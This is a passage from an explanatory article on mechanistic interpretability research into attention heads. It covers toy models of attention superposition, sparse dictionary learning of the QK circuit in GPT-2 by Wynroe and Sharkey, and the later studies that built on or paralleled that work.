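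Wynroe accepted most of the criticism. They called the post roughly their first attempt at work on superposition, agreed that it had been "pretty sloppy/confused" about the concept, and said the work impressed them much less in retrospect. They had found the one-head solution on paper before training anything. But they pointed out that two heads with a head dimension of 1 also solve the task perfectly, and Chan's table does not fit in a head that small.

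This is a better example than the one in the post because it has more answers than dimensions, which is closer to Chan's definition. A head with one dimension can only add a multiple of a single fixed direction, so two of them have to distinguish ten answers within a plane. Wynroe said these smaller models also rely on the ordering of signals, but the post shows plots only for the larger model, which were easier to read, and it reports split attention only in models with small heads. The post therefore gives less evidence for the ordering in the smaller models, where the argument for superposition is stronger.

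Wynroe still thought two of the ideas were useful. One is that different heads may attend to different important tokens rather than all attending to the same one. Wynroe expected this in large language models too, because language often requires attention to many things at once, but offered no measurements. The other is that attention to one token can carry information about the whole context. When a head attends to its second-choice token, its first choice must be absent, and the OV circuit can use that information. This second idea holds whether or not the toy model is in superposition, and it is a useful correction to the habit of analysing the QK and OV circuits separately.

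### Features spread across heads

Other researchers continued to look for attention superposition. *Gated Attention Blocks*, from a project in the summer 2023 MATS cohort, proposed a new kind of attention layer that removes one form of attention superposition in toy models. A commenter cited Greenspan and Wynroe's model as an example of a form the new layer does not remove, since the model's heads work together while reading different tokens.

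Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published in January, cited the post alongside other work and presented a toy model that fits the strict definition better. The researchers generated five random "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern and OV matrix, and trained a model to squeeze them into two heads. The model learned a pair of mixing weights for each feature and used the same pair to combine the attention patterns and the OV matrices. If m_i is the pair for feature i, multiplying out the two heads gives

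Σ_i Σ_j (m_i · m_j) A_i W_j x,

where A_i is the attention pattern of feature i and W_j the OV matrix of feature j. Ideally m_i · m_j would be 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise, but five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. The leftover terms send one feature's information along another feature's attention pattern. The trained model arranged the five pairs in a regular geometry like that of ordinary superposition. The researchers tended not to see this when the OV matrices were dense, which fits the idea that superposition relies on sparsity. But they supplied the attention patterns ready-made, so the experiment shows only that heads can store features this way, and not that language models do.

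In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported evidence from language models in *Progress on Attention*. They trained a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model, using 100,000 learned features that could each move information through their own mixture of the layer's heads. When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original equally well, and the features were harder to interpret. The team called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. In a separate test on two layers, describing both together took about half as many active features as describing each alone, which suggests that some features span layers as well as heads.

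*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of much simpler heads, only a few of which are active at any token. In the small model Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads of a layer, and each can write in only one direction. About 25% of the learned heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads. For example, one that predicts a repeat of the word "you" draws almost equally on two original heads.

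Some of their heads narrow down an answer much as Greenspan and Wynroe's do. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 36 and 62, three of the learned heads carry the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three.

Both studies make it likely that real models spread some attention features over several heads. They are weaker evidence for superposition as Chan defines it, because a model could also use several heads for one feature to reduce errors. The features also depend on the method that extracts them, and a different substitute layer might divide the computation differently.

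Jermyn and colleagues thought the main remaining problem was to explain why models attend where they do, which is a question about the QK circuit. Wynroe, who was working on something similar, raised a related point in a LessWrong comment. A QK circuit can apparently pick out a surprising number of token pairs, but if many share a source token, the OV circuit cannot copy different information for each. Wynroe suggested that this may limit how many pairs a head can use more than interference between them does, and thought nobody had explored it outside Anthropic's toy models.

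## Breaking down attention patterns with dictionary learning

Wynroe next tried to work out why attention heads in a real language model attend to the tokens they do. The result, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dates from July 2024. Its only authors are Wynroe and Lee Sharkey, according to the reference list in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which Sharkey also co-wrote.

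Sharkey, Wynroe's mentor at MATS, is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, an AI interpretability company. According to MATS's profile page, *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey previously co-founded Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, after working at the company Conjecture on sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse dictionary learning.

### Features in pairs

Sparse dictionary learning treats a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a token, as sums of a few meaningful parts. Each part is a direction, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. An activation vector x is then roughly

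x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where the d's are the directions and nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. A sparse autoencoder learns both. Its encoder computes the f's from x, its decoder adds up the directions, and training penalises it for reconstructing x badly and for using many features at once. When this works, people can often recognise what a feature responds to, even if the features are in superposition. A transcoder has the same design, but its output is a different activation from its input.

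The QK circuit is awkward for this method because its output depends on two tokens. A head computes a query q from the destination token and a key k from the source token, and the attention score is their dot product. If the query contains features of strength aᵢ along directions pᵢ, and the key contains features of strength bⱼ along directions rⱼ, then

q · k = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (pᵢ · rⱼ).

Every query feature can interact with every key feature, so separate dictionaries for queries and keys would show which concepts a head uses, but not which key features matter to which query features. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split attention scores into pairs of features in a small model that plays the board game Othello.

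The other obstacle is that much of what queries and keys contain has no effect on attention. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 8, 2 and −3. The softmax, which turns scores into weights, gives the first token 99.75% of the attention. If the last score rises from −3 to 0, the first token still gets 99.72%. An ordinary autoencoder would use part of its dictionary to reproduce such differences. It would also reproduce some information that leaks into the queries and keys from the residual stream but is used only by a later layer.

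### Training the dictionaries

Wynroe and Sharkey therefore trained their dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern (the weights after the softmax). They used two transcoders, which both take the normalised residual stream at one layer as input. One predicts the queries of all the layer's heads at once, and the other predicts the keys.

The main loss is the KL divergence between the model's attention pattern and the pattern computed from the predicted queries and keys. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The transcoders could minimize this loss with the wrong queries and keys, because rotating them all in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged. Wynroe and Sharkey prevented this by adding two auxiliary losses. One combines the predicted keys with the model's real queries, and the other combines the predicted queries with its real keys.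 These losses also made early training more stable.

To keep the features sparse, they added an L0.5 penalty, which grows roughly with the square root of each feature's activation. One feature with an activation of 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while four features with an activation of 1 each add 4 in total, so the penalty is lower when the transcoders use a few strong features.

The second step is to find which pairs matter. Multiplying the two decoders together gives a table M with one entry for each query feature, key feature and head. The entry is the score that the pair would add if both features were present at unit strength. The pairs with the largest entries may not matter most, because the score also depends on how strong the features are. A pair with an entry of 5 adds only 1 to the score if its features usually have strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, while a pair with an entry of 0.5 adds 12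 if the strengths are 4 and 6. The features in some pairs with large entries may never occur together in real text, or never in the right order. The model may place such features close together to save space, because they can't interfere with each other.

To deal with this, Wynroe and Sharkey trained a mask over the table while computing scores as

acts_Q @ (M * mask) @ acts_K.

Here acts_Q and acts_K are the activations of the query and key features, @ is matrix multiplication, and * multiplies the table by the mask entry by entry. Every mask value starts at one. Training again minimises the KL divergence from the true pattern, now with a sparsity penalty on the mask, so an entry stays nonzero only if it is needed to reproduce the pattern. The result is meant to be a list of the feature pairs that determine where each head attends.

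### What they found in GPT-2

Wynroe and Sharkey applied the method to layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each dictionary had 2,400 features, of which 14 to 20 were active at a time. Each layer has 12 heads, so the table for one layer has 2,400 × 2,400 × 12 entries, or about 69 million. The mask removed more than 99.9% of them, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000.

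That figure makes the result look sparser than it is, as a footnote in the post acknowledges. Most of the features had died in training, meaning that they never activated, and the mask can remove their entries at no cost. The post gives the number of live features in each layer, from which the last column follows:

| Layer | Live query features | Live key features | Entries with both features live |
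|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 144 | 524 | 905,000 |
| 6 | 157 | 256 | 482,000 |
| 10 | 270 | 466 | 1,510,000 |

About 98% or 99% of the table therefore involves at least one dead feature. According to the footnote, 80% to 90% of the entries among live features were removed. The counts in the post suggest it was at least 89%, so the footnote may describe other runs or define live features differently. By either figure, most possible pairs of live features don't matter, but the reduction is closer to tenfold or twentyfold than to a thousandfold.

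When Wynroe and Sharkey replaced the real attention patterns with the reconstructed ones, GPT-2 predicted text almost as well as before. This is a fairly easy test, because even setting the pattern to zero harms the model little compared with removing other components. The reconstructed patterns also looked right, apart from small errors where a head spreads its attention widely. These are unsurprising, since small mistakes in the scores matter more when no token scores far above the others.

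For a harder check, they returned to the name-copying task that Wynroe and Greenspan had started with. They looked at two heads that earlier researchers had explained. L10H0 (layer 10, head 0) copies names, and L10H7 makes the model less likely to repeat a name. The same pair of features contributed most to both heads' attention to names. The key feature fires on names, most strongly on the last token of multi-token names. The query feature, which looked meaningless at first, fires where a name would make sense next, often after a verb or preposition in a passage about several people.

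Another query feature, which fires on titles that should precede a name, also directs attention to the name feature. L10H0 responds more strongly to some of these query features than to others. Wynroe and Sharkey suggested that this could explain why GPT-2 has so many seemingly redundant name-copying heads, as each may specialise in some of the contexts that call for a name. The example also shows that the QK circuit reveals little on its own, since two heads attend to names for the same reason but then do opposite things with them.

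The table was most useful for a query feature that fired on a large share of tokens and had no obvious meaning from its top examples alone. One of its strongest partners was a key feature that fires only on the token that marks the start of a text. A head with nothing useful to read still has to put its attention somewhere, often on the first token. Wynroe and Sharkey proposed that the query feature causes heads to do this, which would explain why it is active so often.

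They also sampled features at random. In one pair, the query feature fires on months and its partner fires on numbers that could complete a date. But they warned that it is easy to see patterns in a feature's top examples that aren't there, and probably even easier with pairs. Many features and pairs remained "extremely opaque".

### Dead features and other doubts

Between 80% and 95% of features died in both dictionaries. Wynroe and Sharkey suggested that the QK circuit may use few features, or that they may have trained the transcoders badly, since they did not use resampling, a standard technique that restarts dead features. The number of surviving features stayed about the same when they changed the dictionary size and learning rate, which favours the first explanation. But the lack of resampling could have caused features to die in all of these runs.

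The surviving features are also active unusually often. With 14 to 20 active at a time, the average live feature fires on between 3% and 14% of tokens. This would be a problem if the features were in superposition, which relies on sparsity, but none of the dictionaries has more live features than the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream. Interference is more likely within a head, which has only 64 dimensions for its queries and keys.

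In the comments, one reader asked whether training separate autoencoders on the queries and keys in the usual way would have worked as well. Wynroe replied that they had tried this briefly and needed about 16,000 features for comparably good patterns, compared with 2,400 using their method. This is the most direct evidence in the discussion that much of the variation in queries and keys is irrelevant to attention, but it is weak because Wynroe said those autoencoders were probably not well trained, and because the comparison is between dictionary sizes, not numbers of live features.

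The same reader asked how much the auxiliary losses mattered. Wynroe had no clean comparison because the method had changed since the losses were added, but said that runs without them still converged, though more slowly and with slightly worse results. Wynroe thought a better training setup could probably work without them.

Two questions got no answer in the thread. One reader worried that the features might mix up what a token means with where it is, and suggested measuring how much of each feature's variation is explained by token position. If that share was close to 0% or 100% for every feature, the two kinds of information would be well separated. The concern is reasonable for GPT-2, which adds position information directly to the residual stream that both transcoders read. Another reader asked for the code, especially the bias term that the post leaves out of its scoring formula.

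Wynroe and Sharkey tested only three layers of one small model, and the size of the table could make the method difficult to apply to larger models. The table grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes, so dictionaries of 16,000 features each would need about 3 billion entries for 12 heads.

The method also leaves out the OV circuit, as Wynroe and Sharkey acknowledged. They expected that circuit to be easier because it involves neither pairs of features nor a softmax. One commenter suggested training one autoencoder before the attention layer and another after it, then using the OV matrix to calculate how strongly each feature in the first feeds each feature in the second. Wynroe called the idea promising and similar to things they were already trying. He expected the hard part to be "stitching together" the QK and OV circuits, and was unsure how far to treat the two as independent.

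### Tracing attention in a larger model

A year later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic connected the two halves in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For a given prompt, they split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features and ranked them by size. They also calculated how much each head carries from one feature to another, which shows what the attention is for.

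In one example, the model reads about visits to Aunt Sally and has to predict the name after a later "Aunt". The heads that find "Sally" combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only within the QK circuits of the relevant heads, the model predicted typical aunts' names instead of "Sally". The 2024 post has no comparable test of whether changing one feature changes the model's output.

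Kamath and colleagues explain the attention scores, but acknowledge that this doesn't directly explain the attention pattern, which depends on competition between tokens. Wynroe and Sharkey's mask handles this better in principle, because training keeps a pair only if removing it would change the weights after the softmax. Their table also covers a head's behaviour across many texts, while Kamath and colleagues' method starts from one prompt at a time.

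*HeadVis*, a later Anthropic study by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), describes a case in which single prompts mislead. It examines a head that links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the model reads as "1" and "776". The feature pairs in individual examples suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers varied only the year in a prompt, it attended strongly only up to 1986. Wynroe and Sharkey also relied on examples to interpret their feature pairs, so their readings could be wrong in the same way.

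Kamath and colleagues describe earlier work that used a "sparsity-penalized learnable mask" on interactions between features. They are probably referring to Wynroe and Sharkey's post, which they present as related work without saying that they built on it.

### Starting from a known feature

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training a dictionary at all. Their method starts with a feature that the researcher has already chosen, such as whether a word belongs to the category that a question asks about. They collect queries and keys for which it matches and others for which it doesn't, and calculate

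ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match],

where E is an average and q kᵀ is a grid that multiplies every coordinate of the query by every coordinate of the key. If everything else is the same in both groups, it cancels out, and ΔC contains only the interaction that the feature causes. A standard matrix factorisation then shows how many dimensions the feature takes up, and which ones.

In Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the researchers studied heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping these coordinates between two words moved attention from one to the other, though not all of it, so the heads must also use something else. In a task about which object is in which box, the order of the boxes took up two or three dimensions, and the identity of the object took up nine or ten.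 Wynroe and Sharkey's dictionaries consist of single directions, so they might split a feature like object identity into many pairs.

However, the method requires researchers to know what to look for. In toy experiments, it also stopped recovering the right number of dimensions when the features had to share space in the head. Lee and colleagues cite the 2024 post, misspelling Wynroe's name as "Wynrow", as an earlier attempt that learns a sparse mask, and contrast it with their own method, which needs no training. They call decomposition without human supervision, which Wynroe and Sharkey had attempted, a natural next step.

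### Sharkey's turn to the weights

By June 2025, when Filan (2025) interviewed Sharkey for *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey had moved away from dictionary learning and was working on a way to break up a network's weights instead of its activations. One reason is that dictionaries approximate a network with functions of a different form from its own, which makes it hard to relate the explanation back to the weights. For example, a head computes queries and keys from the normalised residual stream with a linear map, but the 2024 method imitates it with transcoders, which have a nonlinear encoder. The transcoders may therefore produce the right pattern through a different computation.

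Bushnaq and colleagues applied the newest version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction v and writes to one direction u. Training looks for pieces of which only a few are needed for any token. The others must be removable in any combination, even one that an adversary has picked to do as much damage as possible. For a single head, leaving aside the effect of position, the QK circuit becomes

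W_QK = Σ_c Σ_c′ v_c (u_c · u_c′) v_c′ᵀ,

where c runs over the query pieces and c′ over the key pieces. This has the same structure as Wynroe and Sharkey's table, with u_c · u_c′ in place of an entry in M. The difference is that the pieces come from the model's own weights.

The two methods also gave some similar results. In the layer that Bushnaq and colleagues studied most closely, only 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces were in use. Wynroe and Sharkey had found few live features, with more for keys than for queries in every layer. The similarity makes it more plausible that Wynroe and Sharkey's low counts reflected how attention works and not just poor training, although the models differ and a piece of a weight matrix isn't the same thing as a feature.

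Some pieces are also active nearly all the time. One query piece matters on 97% of tokens and, together with a key piece that matters on almost all tokens, directs attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them heavily. This is clearer evidence that heads share work than the 2024 post offered. Wynroe and Sharkey had suggested only that their table could help find such sharing by showing which pairs affect several heads. The newer method also accounts explicitly for the distance between tokens, which is simpler here because the model does not add position information to the residual stream.

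Bushnaq and colleagues cite the 2024 post as one of several activation-based attempts, but do not describe their own method as an extension of it. They say that satisfactory methods for attention spread across heads have been hard to find. Their decomposition has weaknesses too, since some combinations of the pieces it marks as unneeded can still matter a great deal. When an adversary took 20 steps to choose which of these pieces to remove, the model's output changed moderately, with a KL divergence of 0.83, but with 320 steps the divergence rose to 40.2.
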